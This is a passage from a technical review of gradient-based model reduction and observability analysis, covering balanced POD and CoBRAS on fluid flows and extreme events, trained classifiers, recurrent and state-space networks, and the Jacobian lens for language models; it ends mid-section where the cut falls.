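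### A system that repeats every five steps

Ma and colleagues tested balanced POD on a linear system whose matrices vary with a period of five steps. The system had 30 state variables, 30 outputs and one input, so they could again compute the exact answer. Without output projection, the method needs five adjoint runs per output, or 150 in total. Keeping 1, 2, 6 or 10 projected outputs at each step reduces this to 5, 10, 30 or 50 runs.

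The error with ten projected outputs was almost identical to the error with all 30. Even one or two gave models that Ma and colleagues considered satisfactory. They also tried a single projection for all five steps instead of a separate one for each. The single projection did about as well or slightly better at ranks one and two, but worse at rank six.

This test was easy because the matrices that update the state were diagonal, with random entries between 0.16 and 0.96. Each state variable decayed without influencing the others, so the temporary growth that makes channel flow hard to model could not occur. The experiment confirms that the algorithm approximates balanced truncation when the dynamics vary in time, but it included no comparison with ordinary POD.

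### Three variables with one hidden amplifier

Linear tests can't show whether gradients averaged along trajectories work. For that, Otto and colleagues started with a nonlinear system of three variables, driven by an input u:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 20x₁x₃ + u
dx₂/dt = −2x₂ + 20x₂x₃ + u
dx₃/dt = −5x₃ + u

The output is x₁ + x₂ + x₃. x₃ decays fastest, but it amplifies the other two variables before it does. With no input and all three variables starting at 1, after half a time unit x₁ has grown to about 24 and x₂ to about 14, while x₃ has shrunk to 0.08. x₃ looks negligible when the variables are ranked by variance.

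However, x₃ has a large effect on the output. Raising its starting value from 1 to 1.1 makes x₁ about 44% larger half a time unit later, while the same increase in the starting value of x₁ makes x₁ only 10% larger. A two-dimensional model that drops x₃ loses the variable that determines the size of the response.

Otto and colleagues trained two-dimensional models on 22 states sampled from two runs, one with all variables starting at 0.5 and the other with all starting at 1. They tested the models on 100 runs with starting values drawn at random between 0 and 1, and on a run driven by a sine wave. CoBRAS, their method of balancing state and gradient covariances, predicted about as accurately as trajectory-based optimisation for oblique projections (TrOOP), which adjusts the projection by gradient descent until the two-dimensional model's errors on the training runs are low. CoBRAS uses a single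 matrix decomposition and does not run a two-dimensional model during training.

### A jet with 100,000 state variables

The jet experiment is a much harder test. Otto and colleagues simulated a round jet from a nozzle, in which small disturbances near the nozzle grow rapidly before leaving the simulated region. The output was the whole velocity field, so backpropagating from each value separately was infeasible.

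The researchers ran 12 training trajectories from disturbances of different sizes and sampled each trajectory at 100 times. Along each one, they solved the adjoint equations ten times, with random output weights and a horizon of 40 sampling intervals. These 120 backward runs took about as much computation as simulating the jet for 120 × 40 = 4,800 intervals. They also extended each training trajectory by 40 intervals so that a full horizon followed the last sampled states, which added 480 intervals of simulation.

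Perturbing every coordinate in a one-sided sweep at a single base state would have taken 100,001 runs of 40 intervals, or about 4 million intervals. That is more than 800 times the computation of the 120 backward runs, which covered 4,800 intervals. The jet simulation took about 180 seconds per 100 intervals. At that speed, if the runs are done one after another, the backward runs take 2.4 hours and the sweep takes 83 days. The sweep would describe one state in full, whereas the backward runs sampled states along all 12 trajectories with some random error.

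Otto and colleagues tested the resulting 40-dimensional models on 25 new trajectories. POD reconstructed the states with the smallest error at nearly all times, but its model missed the growth of the disturbance. They think this is because POD's most energetic modes lay mostly downstream, far from where the growth begins. Balanced POD, computed from the flow linearised around its steady state, captured the early growth but blew up once nonlinear effects became important.

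CoBRAS captured the early growth and then produced flows that looked physically plausible, but its predictions were quantitatively accurate only for a short time. Models of some dimensions were accurate however the gradients were sampled, while others blew up on some of the larger disturbances after about 30 sampling intervals. Longer horizons and more gradients gave similar or slightly better results, so a shortage of gradients was probably not the main problem.

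The gradient-based CoBRAS directions did not give a good enough projection by themselves, but they were more useful as a starting point for TrOOP. When TrOOP started from the POD directions, it stalled after roughly 20 iterations, apparently near a poor local minimum. When it started from the CoBRAS directions instead, it reached a lower training error, and the resulting model predicted the later flow much better.

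Otto and colleagues also used the same 120 backward runs to find nonlinear coordinates. They replaced the inner products in CoBRAS with a kernel, a function that measures similarity between states, and fitted the small model to the data by regression. With 15 coordinates, this model predicted the flow accurately even at late times. Models fitted in the same way to coordinates from a kernel version of PCA did no better than predicting no disturbance at all, so the difference came from the coordinates. The improvement over the 40-dimensional CoBRAS model can't be attributed to the coordinates alone, because the way of building the model had also changed.

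### Backpropagation in place of a hand-written adjoint

Otto and colleagues had to solve adjoint equations for the jet. Zolman and colleagues wrote their simulators in JAX, an automatic-differentiation library, and obtained the gradients by backpropagation. They looked for the causes of rare, extreme events, which are difficult for POD because they contribute few snapshots and often begin as low-energy disturbances.

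Zolman and colleagues first studied the Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional fluid flow driven by a force that varies sinusoidally in space. On a 256 × 256 grid, the state has 65,536 variables. The output was the fluid's energy dissipation rate, which is usually low, with occasional bursts. They computed 4,000 gradients along one long trajectory, each over a horizon of four time units. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward runs, these gradients take about as much as 12,000 short runs, while a one-sided finite-difference sweep at a single state would take 65,537.

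The leading adjoint modes were simple waves, with one wavelength along the flow or four across it. Farazmand and Sapsis had identified the same waves in 2017 by searching for the starting state that most increases the energy input. Their method was different, so the agreement is good evidence that the gradients found the right mechanism.

As in the channel flow, the balancing modes added little to what POD had shown. The first two looked identical to the first two POD modes, while the adjoint modes were different. When Zolman and colleagues plotted the states in the two leading adjoint coordinates, ordinary states formed a ring with the bursts inside it, whereas the two overlapped in the two leading POD coordinates.

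They then trained a classifier to predict from these coordinates whether a burst would occur within a given time. With two CoBRAS coordinates, the classifier detected most bursts for prediction windows of up to about eight time units, and about half of them for windows of 16 or more. With POD, it needed at least eight coordinates to do as well. It also did better with the two CoBRAS coordinates than with the full state of 65,536 variables, presumably because a classifier trained on so many variables has to find the few relevant ones.

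Those results are for a Reynolds number of 40. CoBRAS also predicted bursts better than POD at higher Reynolds numbers when each used two coordinates, but the gap narrowed above 60.

The horizon affected the modes more than it affected the predictions. With a horizon of one time unit, the wave with four wavelengths across the flow ranked first. With four units it appeared in the third and fourth modes, and with eight it was no longer clearly visible among the first six. Classifiers using four modes performed almost identically at all three horizons.

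### Steering the flow away from a burst

To test whether the two coordinates describe a cause of the bursts, Zolman and colleagues built a controller. Once per time unit, it computes the two adjoint coordinates of the flow and pushes the state back towards the ring. They started the flow from a state that they had not used to compute the modes. This state led to several bursts without control and none with it. The squared length of the push was at most about 0.5% of that of the state.

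This is causal evidence, but the published comparison for this flow covers only one trajectory, with and without control. Pushing equally hard in other directions would have shown how much the effect depends on direction.

The controller also uses the adjoint modes only to measure the state, and pushes along the balancing modes, which for this flow resemble the POD modes. The result supports the claim that these two coordinates control the bursts. It doesn't test the central claim in an observability analysis, that a push of a given length changes the output most along the adjoint modes.

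### Coupled oscillators and rogue waves

The second system consists of 101 coupled FitzHugh–Nagumo oscillators, a simple model of firing neurons, with two variables each and slightly different settings. Usually only some of them fire together, but occasionally they all do. The system has no obvious waves to recognise. The output is the oscillators' average energy over the next 100 time units.

The adjoint modes had a sharp peak at oscillator 23, in both of its variables. Ansmann and colleagues found in 2013 that an extreme event becomes much more likely once 23 oscillators are active. The oscillators fire roughly in numerical order, so oscillator 23 is the one that brings the network to this threshold. The POD modes put more weight on low-numbered oscillators, which are active more often, and almost none on the second variable of each oscillator, because its values are about ten times smaller.

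Differences in scale also affect gradients, but they can't explain the peak at oscillator 23, because it stands out among variables of the same kind. The signs of the modes are also informative, since activity spreads and the network synchronises when the two variables of oscillator 23 have the same sign, but the network returns to normal when they have opposite signs.

A classifier using two CoBRAS coordinates predicted whether an extreme event would occur within 50 time units. On held-out data, it was right for 96% of the states with no event ahead and 87% of those with one. A controller that acted only when the classifier predicted an event kept the network from synchronising in a trajectory where it otherwise would have.

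The third system models rogue waves in the deep ocean, which affect only a small stretch of water and are therefore poorly suited to modes that cover the whole domain. Zolman and colleagues instead took the energy in a small moving window as the output and shifted every snapshot so that the window was in the same place. The wave equation is the same everywhere, so modes computed for one window apply to every window, and sliding the modes along the wave gives a set of coordinates at each point.

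Six of these local modes accounted for 99% of the singular-value energy, while POD on an eighth of the domain needed more than twice as many. The modes were about 10 wide, compared with about 1.6 for the window, and reached further to the left, the side from which faster waves catch up with the window. The gradients thus recovered where a rogue wave gets its energy, although the output contained only the energy inside the window.

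A classifier based on the local coordinates predicted extreme waves 200 time units ahead. It was correct at 97.7% of the points that did not precede an extreme wave and 92.7% of those that did. Even at these rates, if only one point in a hundred preceded an extreme wave, about 71% of the alarms would be false. The controller used eight modes and acted on at most 3% of the domain at any time. Under its control, the waves grew a little at first but stayed below the extreme threshold.

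Earlier research on all three systems had identified a mechanism or a critical length scale that Zolman and colleagues could compare with their modes. These independent results make simulated systems good test cases. Most trained networks have no comparable results, so a researcher who found a peak at one hidden unit would have to establish by other means that it mattered.

### Gradients from a neural surrogate

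Many simulators can't be differentiated, and experimental data come with no simulator. For these cases, Zolman and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the system and backpropagated through the network. They tried this on the Kolmogorov flow, using only recorded snapshots. They trained a Fourier neural operator, a network that processes a field partly through its wave components, to predict the flow one time unit ahead by minimising the mean squared error.

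It was not obvious that this would work, because a network can predict well and still have badly wrong derivatives. Suppose the true function is f(x) = x and the network has learned x + 0.01·sin(1000x). Its predictions are never off by more than 0.01, but its derivative ranges between −9 and 11 when it should be 1. Training on prediction error alone does little to remove such ripples.

In the Kolmogorov flow, the first two modes from the surrogate were nearly identical to those from the differentiable simulator and contained the same two kinds of wave. Averaging many gradients probably helped, since errors that vary from state to state tend to add a little to every direction, while a consistent error would tilt the leading modes. The close match covers only the first two modes of one flow, and Zolman and colleagues list better surrogate gradients as an open problem.

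## Measurements in trained feedforward, recurrent and state-space networks

Researchers can count the directions in a trained network that affect its outputs and check whether the network works without the others, even if they have no independently known mechanism to compare their results with. Hamadouche and Hussain did both for two image classifiers.

### Ranks by layer in two image classifiers

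One classifier recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the other sorts small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Both have four fully connected hidden layers with the SiLU activation function, which is similar to the rectified linear unit but smooth. Each network's only outputs are its ten logits.

At each layer, Hamadouche and Hussain computed the exact Jacobian J, with one row per logit, and averaged JᵀJ to get the gradient covariance G. They used 256 images for MNIST and 512 for CIFAR-10, which required 2,560 and 5,120 gradients. They estimated the covariance of the hidden states, S, from 2,000 images for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10. The table shows how many directions their 99.99% threshold keeps for S, G and the balanced matrix S^(1/2)GS^(1/2). The balanced matrix's nonzero eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the snapshot product YᵀX, so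 they rank directions by both activity and relevance to the output.

| Network and measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: width | 256 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| MNIST: activity (S) | 251 | 249 | 250 | 248 |
| MNIST: observable (G) | 218 | 218 | 215 | 10 |
| MNIST: balanced | 114 | 90 | 63 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10: width | 2,048 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 512 |
| CIFAR-10: activity (S) | 2,035 | 769 | 1,012 | 503 |
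| CIFAR-10: observable (G) | 765 | 923 | 501 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10: balanced | 410 | 521 | 398 | 10 |

The 10 in the last column follows from the linear readout, which gives J the same ten rows for every image. A network with random, untrained weights would also give 10. If the outputs were the class probabilities, which don't change when the same constant is added to every logit, the rank would be at most nine.

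The ranks at the earlier layers depend on what the network learned. For any one image, J has only ten rows, so at most ten directions matter. It takes at least 22 images to span 218 directions, which means the relevant directions differ from image to image. A Gramian computed for one image would miss most of the 218.

However, the 99.99% threshold also counts very weak directions. Suppose each eigenvalue in a layer of 256 units is 4% smaller than the one before. Reaching 99.99% of the total then takes 220 directions, close to the measured 218, but reaching 90% takes only 57, and the effective rank is about 25. A layer with 218 equal eigenvalues and 38 zeros would have almost the same rank at the 99.99% threshold, but an effective rank of 218. These two layers would need very different numbers of gradients for a good estimate, yet they can't be told apart from the published ranks alone.

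The number of images also limits the estimate of the weakest directions. In the first CIFAR-10 layer, a covariance in 2,048 dimensions is estimated from 512 images, and more images would probably raise the count of 765 somewhat.

In the second CIFAR-10 layer, the observable rank (923) is higher than the activity rank (769), so the logits are sensitive to some directions along which the hidden state hardly varies. An observability analysis would keep these directions, but the balanced rank (521) excludes them.

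### Accuracy without the other directions

To test the directions, Hamadouche and Hussain projected the hidden states onto them and replaced the discarded part with its average, without retraining the network. They also built smaller networks whose layer widths equal the balanced ranks, and compared both the projected and the smaller networks with networks from which they had pruned whole units. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent.

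| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 96.60 | 54.45 |
| Projected onto observable directions | 96.60 | 54.52 |
| Projected onto balanced directions | 96.00 | 53.71 |
| Pruned to the balanced widths | 34.50 | 11.40 |
| Pruned to the balanced widths, then fine-tuned | 91.75 | 55.22 |
| New network with the balanced widths | 95.45 | 54.44 |
| Linear classifier | 90.70 | 38.71 |

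The most relevant test here is projecting the hidden state onto the observable directions. On CIFAR-10, this removes 1,283 of the 2,048 dimensions in the first layer and 2,409 of the 4,608 dimensions overall, with no loss of accuracy. Because the projection moves the hidden state by a finite distance, the result also supports using the gradients for changes that are not infinitesimal.

But a projection at a threshold of 99.99% should barely change the outputs, and Hamadouche and Hussain didn't project onto random directions or the same number of principal components for comparison. If 765 principal components had also preserved the accuracy, the gradients would have added little.

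The balanced projection loses 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST, or 12 of the 2,000 test images. It keeps far fewer dimensions, but part of the loss may come from the type of projection. Balanced POD uses the adjoint modes to compute the reduced state and the balancing modes to reconstruct the full state. Hamadouche and Hussain instead project orthogonally onto the span of the balancing modes.

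Suppose the output is y = h₁ and the two units have covariance matrix [[1, 1], [1, 2]]. The balancing mode then points along (1, 1). Projecting the state (1, 0) orthogonally onto this mode gives (0.5, 0.5), which lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. Using the adjoint mode to compute the coefficient gives h₁ = 1 and a reconstructed state of (1, 1), which keeps the output at 1. In the classifiers' last hidden layer, the adjoint modes would reproduce all ten logits exactly from ten numbers, while orthogonal projection generally doesn't.

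The comparison with pruning suggests that mixtures of units matter. With the same number of dimensions per layer and no retraining, accuracy on MNIST is 96.00% after balanced projection and 34.50% after pruning. On CIFAR-10, pruning leaves the network close to chance accuracy. However, pruning methods usually score units by their local importance, so the gap reflects a different criterion as well as the restriction to whole units.

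In another baseline, Hamadouche and Hussain used the SVD to cut the weight matrices to half their rank, and accuracy fell to 85.50% on MNIST and 39.06% on CIFAR-10. Their parameter counts for these networks, 332,092 and 8,264,764, are possible only if the output layer was also cut from rank ten to rank five. That confines the ten logits to five dimensions, which would harm any ten-way classifier. The low accuracies therefore reveal little about the hidden layers and are weak evidence that hidden states are a better guide than weights.

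The study's headline result is a set of smaller networks. On MNIST, the new network has 106,323 parameters instead of 400,906. On CIFAR-10, it has about 1.7 million instead of 10 million, runs about three times as fast, and is practically as accurate as the original. These networks take only four integers, the layer widths, from the gradient analysis, and their weights are newly initialized. Their accuracy therefore supports the choice of widths but is almost no evidence that the estimated directions are right.

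The experiments also lack a proper control for the widths. The fine-tuned pruned networks have the same widths as the new ones, so comparing them shows the effect of different starting weights. The pruned networks did worse than the new network on MNIST and better on CIFAR-10. Testing the widths would require training networks with the same number of parameters but different widths. For MNIST, a network with four hidden layers of 97 units has 105,643 parameters, almost the same number as the balanced network. If it also reached about 95%, the ranks would have contributed little beyond setting the overall size.

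The CIFAR-10 results give a particular reason to want this control. The smaller network has a lower test cross-entropy than the full network (1.52 against 1.74) at the same accuracy. The full network was probably overfitting, in which case many ways of shrinking it might have preserved its accuracy. Training the smaller network to imitate the full one's logits (distillation) raised its accuracy to 54.65% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 95.45% to 94.70% on MNIST. Differences of this size may be due to chance, since there is only one figure per method and no repeated runs.

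### Jacobians in two very small networks

Moon asks which individual units matter, using networks small enough to check by hand. The first is the earlier example, which has one input, two hidden layers of two units each, one output, and weights that Moon set by hand. Moon differentiates the hidden units with respect to the input to get the controllability Gramian, and the output with respect to the hidden units to get the observability Gramian. He then multiplies the two Gramians and scores each unit by its contribution to the leading eigenvectors of the product.

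In the first hidden layer, unit 1 scores 0.191 and unit 2 scores 0.020. With only one input, the leading eigenvector is the vector of the units' responses to that input, so the scores rank the units by controllability alone. Backpropagating from the output through both layers with Moon's weights gives gradients of about 0.27 for unit 1 and −0.37 for unit 2. The output is therefore more sensitive to unit 2, although unit 2's score is about a tenth of unit 1's. This example illustrates the earlier distinction between balancing modes, which the scores use, and adjoint modes, which are the eigenvectors of the transposed product.

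The second network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and two outputs. Moon reports that the observabilities of the three units in the second layer fall from 0.385, 0.082 and 0.172 at the input (0.3, −0.2) to 0.140, 0.030 and 0.050 at (−2, −2), where many units are nearly switched off.

At (−2, −2), however, the printed weights give about 0.35, 0.06 and 0.30, which don't match the second set of figures and add up to slightly more than the total at the first input. The first hidden layer is nearly saturated there, so the input has little effect on the units. But the observability of the second layer depends on the derivatives after it, which stay well away from zero. Saturation in one layer therefore reduces the controllability of later layers without necessarily reducing their observability. Unit 3 is less than half as observable as unit 1 at the first input but nearly as observable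 at the second, which supports averaging over many inputs.

Islam and Bhadani trained their network on 1,500 simulated runs of an electrical circuit with a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor. The network, one of the continuous-depth networks mentioned earlier, uses three layers of 64 units to compute the rate of change of the state. The state consists of just two physical quantities, the current and the capacitor's voltage, so the study doesn't measure the observability of the 64-unit layers.

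To compare the learned system with the true circuit, Islam and Bhadani extended the state to five coordinates by adding the squares and the product of the two quantities. They estimated the Gramians from perturbations of 0.05 instead of gradients. The network's observability eigenvalues were within 2% of the true circuit's, which were 2.659, 0.295, 0.168, 0.022 and 0.002. The network had therefore learned nearly the right sensitivities even though it was trained only to match trajectories, at least for a smooth system of two variables.

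The five coordinates are not independent, though, because the current and the voltage determine the other three. An ordinary Gramian of the circuit therefore has only two eigenvalues. The circuit is linear, so one can compute them exactly. With the voltage as the output, they are about 1.39 and 0.36 over a long horizon. A more direct test would be to backpropagate through the trained network and compare the result with these two numbers.

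### Exact conditions for recurrent networks

For recurrent networks, the theory of observability is older than the measurements. Albertini and Sontag (1992), in *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out when a network is observable if it has the form

h(t+1) = σ(Ah(t) + Bu(t)),  y(t) = Ch(t),

where σ applies the same activation function to every unit. Defourneau and Petreczky (2019), in *Realization theory of recurrent neural networks and rational systems*, restate the result for continuous time. It assumes that every unit receives some input and that no two units have equal or opposite input weights. The network is then observable if it meets two conditions:

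- There is no group of units that the output doesn't read and that send connections only to one another.
- There is no nonzero direction v with both Av = 0 and Cv = 0. A change along such a direction would affect neither the present output nor the next state.

The activation function must also have an "independence property", which means roughly that no combination of its shifted and rescaled copies cancels out. The hyperbolic tangent has this property, but the rectified linear unit doesn't, because doubling its input doubles its output. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the many common networks that use rectified linear units.

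Consider a version of the earlier two-unit network with hyperbolic tangents:

h₁(t+1) = tanh(0.5h₁(t) + a·h₂(t) + u(t)),  h₂(t+1) = tanh(0.5h₂(t) + 2u(t)),  y(t) = h₁(t).

The matrix A is invertible, so the second condition always holds. If a = 0, unit 2 feeds only into itself and not into the output, so the first condition fails. For any other a, the network is observable, and as in the linear case, a = 0.001 gives the same result as a = 1. The first condition depends only on which weights are zero, and ordinary training leaves hardly any weight exactly zero, so almost every trained network satisfies it.

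The example also shows that the two conditions differ, because with a = 0 the network meets one and fails the other. The supplement to *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (Hasani, Amini and colleagues, 2018) treats them as equivalent. Anyone who checks only whether A is invertible could therefore mistake a disconnected unit for an observable one.

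A positive answer is also weak because a network counts as observable if *some* input sequence makes any two starting states produce different outputs, even if that sequence never occurs in practice. If a = 0, the output is h₁ + h₂ and the updates are linear, raising h₁ and lowering h₂ by the same small amount ε never changes the output. With hyperbolic tangents, the network meets both conditions, because an input can push the two units to points where their slopes differ. From h = (0, 0), the same change in state alters the next output by about 0.17ε for an input of 1, about 0.015ε for an input of 0.1, and not at all for an input of 0. If the inputs in use are mostly near zero, this direction barely affects the output. A gradient covariance over those inputs would show how small the effect is.

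Later results give more than a yes-or-no answer about observability, but they don't measure how much the outputs differ. In *Recurrent neural networks coupled with linear systems*, Albertini and Dai Pra give an algorithm for networks with some linear units that finds every pair of states the outputs can't distinguish. It would leave out a pair whose outputs differ by only one part in a billion.

Exact tests for more general networks are also hard to compute. Defourneau and Petreczky call the standard rank conditions "not computationally effective" and propose rewriting the network as a system of polynomials or ratios of polynomials, which computer algebra can analyse. For hyperbolic tangents, the rewritten system has one variable for each pair of unit and possible input value. With ten possible input values, a network of 64 units needs 640 variables and one of 4,096 units needs 40,960, which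 is far too many for most exact algebraic methods.

### Measuring a gated recurrent network

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) are even harder to analyse exactly because their gates multiply one signal by another. Hasani and colleagues therefore took each LSTM cell out of a trained network, fed it a step input and a sine wave, and recorded how strongly and quickly it responded. They then disabled one cell at a time in the full network and measured the increase in error to check whether the cells that responded strongly mattered.

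Hasani and colleagues tested networks of 128 cells on four tasks. In the networks that classified handwritten digits pixel by pixel and predicted carbon dioxide levels, disabling a cell did more damage if the cell responded strongly. In the network that predicted protein structure, the damage was about the same for every cell. They interpret this as a sign that the cells contributed equally, as they had predicted from their measures. But the sine-wave responses varied much more in the protein network (0.68 ± 0.22) than in the carbon dioxide network (0.27 ± 0.04), so the strength of a cell's response did not reliably predict its effect on the output.

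This is expected because an isolated cell's response shows how easily an input can drive it, while its effect on the output depends on how the other cells and the readout use its value. Disabling cells one at a time measures that effect directly, but would miss two cells whose effects cancel or that can replace each other.

Adjoint snapshots would measure the effect for every direction at once. The first decision is what counts as the state. An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, the memory c and the cell outputs m:

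c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ z(t),  m(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t)).

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates, and z is the new content. The gates and the new content depend on the current input and m(t−1). The next step uses both c(t) and m(t), so the state is the two vectors stacked. For 128 cells, it has 256 dimensions. With several layers, it includes both vectors from every layer. Leaving out c would omit anything a cell stores while its output gate is closed.

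Within one step, the network computes m(t) from c(t), so an automatic-differentiation library's gradient with respect to c(t) includes the effect that passes through m(t). Stacking this gradient with the gradient with respect to m(t) counts that effect twice. For example, if a later output has a gradient of 0.3 with respect to a cell's memory when m(t) stays fixed, and 0.4 with respect to m(t), then with an output gate of 0.5 and a memory near zero, the library returns 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 for the memory instead of 0.3. Cutting the computation graph at step t and restarting the network with c(t) and m(t) as separate inputs fixes this. It also prevents double counting between layers, which would otherwise occur because a lower layer's m(t) feeds the layer above it within the same step.

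For an LSTM with outputs at many steps, the measurement would then go as follows:

1. Run the network on typical sequences, and save c and m at randomly chosen steps.
2. Divide each entry by its standard deviation. The entries of m lie between −1 and 1, while those of c can grow much larger, so equal nudges to the raw values would not be comparable.
3. Restart from each saved state with the inputs that followed it, and run for T steps.
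4. Weight all the outputs at random, backpropagate to the saved state and keep the stacked gradient.
5. Compute the SVD of the gradients without subtracting their mean.
6. Repeat with new sequences, and measure the principal angles between the two leading subspaces.

The pixel-by-pixel digit classifier is simpler, because its ten logits appear only after the last of 784 pixels. Ten backward passes per image give the exact Jacobian, and because the output comes at a single step, the same passes also give the correct gradients for every earlier state. The only correction needed is for the double counting between c and m. One could then compare the relevant directions in the state after 100 pixels with those after 700. Gradients that cross hundreds of steps may shrink almost to nothing or grow very large, which limits what one can learn from them about early states.

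With 256 dimensions, a forward perturbation sweep takes 257 rollouts per state. The ten backward passes take as much computation as 21 rollouts, about a twelfth of the sweep. The network is small enough to check the gradients against full sweeps in a handful of contexts, which would be impractical with tens of thousands of state variables. The gradients could also be compared with the damage that Hasani and colleagues measured by disabling cells.

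### State-space layers

A state-space layer with fixed matrices needs no sampling at all, because its Gramian solves the Lyapunov equation from the section on linear theory. Many such layers use a diagonal A, so each state variable decays independently at its own rate. With one output and real decay factors a₁, a₂ and so on, the solution is simply

Wᵢⱼ = cᵢcⱼ / (1 − aᵢaⱼ),

where cᵢ is the output weight of state variable i. A variable with a decay factor of 0.9 and an output weight of 1 has a diagonal entry of 5.26, and one with a factor of 0.99 has an entry of 50.25. For a horizon of T steps, one multiplies each entry by 1 − (aᵢaⱼ)^T. At 100 steps, the slower variable's entry is about 43.5.

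Gradient-based software should reproduce these numbers for a single layer, so comparing its output with them is a useful way to check the code before applying it to a whole network.

Yes-or-no observability tests also exist for these layers. *Observability conditions for neural state-space models with eigenvalues* (Gracyk, 2025) adds terms to the training loss that push the layer towards observability, so that the initial hidden state can be recovered from the outputs. The simplest tests use determinants of n by n matrices, and their computation grows as n³ or n⁴, so much of the paper is about finding conditions that require less computation.

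For a diagonal A with distinct entries and one output, the layer is observable if every output weight is nonzero. Two state variables with decay factors of 0.9 and 0.9001 pass this test, but the smaller eigenvalue of their Gramian is only about 0.0000007, compared with about 10.5 for the larger one. Their responses are so similar that increasing either one can have almost the same effect on the output. Gracyk warns that even rounding error can make a matrix appear to have full rank.

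Compression can exploit the near-duplicates by replacing two variables with one. Balanced truncation finds such cases from the Hankel singular values, which for a fixed linear layer also come from Lyapunov equations. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, discussed earlier, uses balanced truncation to shrink the layers during training. Moon notes that Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025) use the Hankel singular values as a regulariser during training, which makes the resulting models highly compressible. These results show that a network can be trained to use few state variables, but they don't establish how many it would use if trained without such compression or regularisation.

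Mamba and similar layers recompute some of their matrices from the input at every step. Gracyk writes Mamba with fixed matrices, so the conditions apply to it only as an approximation. The general Gramian for matrices that change with time, which Islam and Bhadani give in continuous form, still applies. In discrete time, one can compute it backward from the end of the horizon:

W(t) = C(t)ᵀC(t) + A(t)ᵀW(t+1)A(t),

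starting with W = 0 after the last output.

Suppose a layer has one state variable, outputs it with a weight of 1, and multiplies it by e^(−Δ) at each step, where the input determines Δ. If Δ is 0.1 at both updates, the Gramian of the starting state over three outputs is 1 + 0.82 + 0.67 = 2.49. If the first input raises Δ to 2, the state shrinks to about 14% of its value in one step, and the Gramian falls to 1.03. One therefore has to average the Gramian over typical input sequences, as with nonlinear networks.

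For each sequence, though, the calculation is exact, even for large changes to the starting state, because the outputs are linear in that state as long as the matrices depend on the layer's input and not on its state. If each channel has only 16 state variables, W(t) is a 16 by 16 matrix, so random output projections are also unnecessary.

Backpropagation is needed when the outputs of interest lie beyond the layer. Let g(t) be the gradient of the network's final output with respect to the layer's output at step t. For a fixed layer, the gradient with respect to the starting state is the sum over t of (Aᵗ)ᵀCᵀg(t). Its average outer product equals the layer's own Gramian if the vectors g(t) have identity covariance and are uncorrelated between steps. Using the closed-form Gramian therefore amounts to treating the rest of the network as a random output projection.

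In real networks, a layer's own Gramian can be a poor guide to how much each state variable affects the final output. Suppose that a layer has two state variables with decay factors of 0.9 and −0.9 and output weights of 1, and that the next layer adds up the outputs over time. The layer's own Gramian gives both variables a diagonal entry of 5.26. But a unit increase in the first adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to the sum, while a unit increase in the second adds 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − … = 0.53. Compression based on the layer alone would treat the two variables alike, even though the first is 361 times as important when measured by squared effect on the final output.

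For a full stack, the state therefore consists of the state variables of every layer, and the gradients have to be backpropagated from the network's final outputs through all the nonlinearities. Each Mamba block also contains a short convolution over recent inputs, whose stored values are part of the state. Eight layers with 1,024 channels and 16 variables per channel have 131,072 state variables, not counting the convolutions. A one-sided forward sweep would take 131,073 rollouts for a single context, while 50 random output projections take the equivalent of 101. Whether 50 are enough depends on how fast the eigenvalues of the whole stack's gradient covariance fall, which can't be determined from the closed-form Gramians of its layers.

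## Measurements in language models: the Jacobian lens

A language model takes as input a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 50,000 or more. Most language models are transformers, which keep a separate hidden state vector, the residual stream, for each position in the text. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, and a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix U, the unembedding, which has one row per token.

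Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They backpropagated through Anthropic's Claude models to find a direction in each layer for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the residual stream along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output that token now or later.

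### How the lens works

Let h(t) be the residual stream at an intermediate layer and position t, and let z(t′) be the final residual stream at position t′ ≥ t. The mean Jacobian J̄ for that layer is the n by n Jacobian of z(t′) with respect to h(t), averaged over prompts and pairs of positions. The rows of UJ̄ are the lens vectors, one per token. To read an activation h, one computes J̄h, normalises it, multiplies by U and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

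Gurnee and colleagues averaged across 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each. For each sequence, they ran one forward pass and n backward passes, one for each entry of the final residual stream. Backward pass i puts a weight of 1 on entry i at every position and returns the gradients for all layers and all earlier positions at once. With n = 4,096, this takes about 4.1 million backward passes, which the software runs in batches. The computation has to run only once per model, and far fewer sequences may be enough, since lenses built from as few as ten prompts outperformed the older methods in their comparison.

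*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the published code sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. For sequences of equal length, this multiplies J̄ by a constant, which the normalisation removes. The code also skips the first 16 positions, whose statistics are unusual because they attract attention regardless of their content.

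Adding up the effects before backpropagating gives a correct mean but not a correct gradient covariance, because effects with opposite signs cancel before they are squared. The all-plus weighting in the three-unit example has the same error.

Some contexts produce much larger Jacobians than others, so Gurnee and colleagues also tried using medians and dropping outliers, but the results changed little. A few extreme contexts would influence a gradient covariance more than they influence a mean Jacobian, because the covariance squares the Jacobians.

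### What the mean leaves out

The lens uses the same kind of backward pass as an observability analysis but averages J instead of JᵀJ. It can therefore miss a direction that strongly affects the outputs if the effect changes sign between contexts.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show exactly how much the averaging removes. For a direction v of length one, they write the length of J̄v as a product of three factors:

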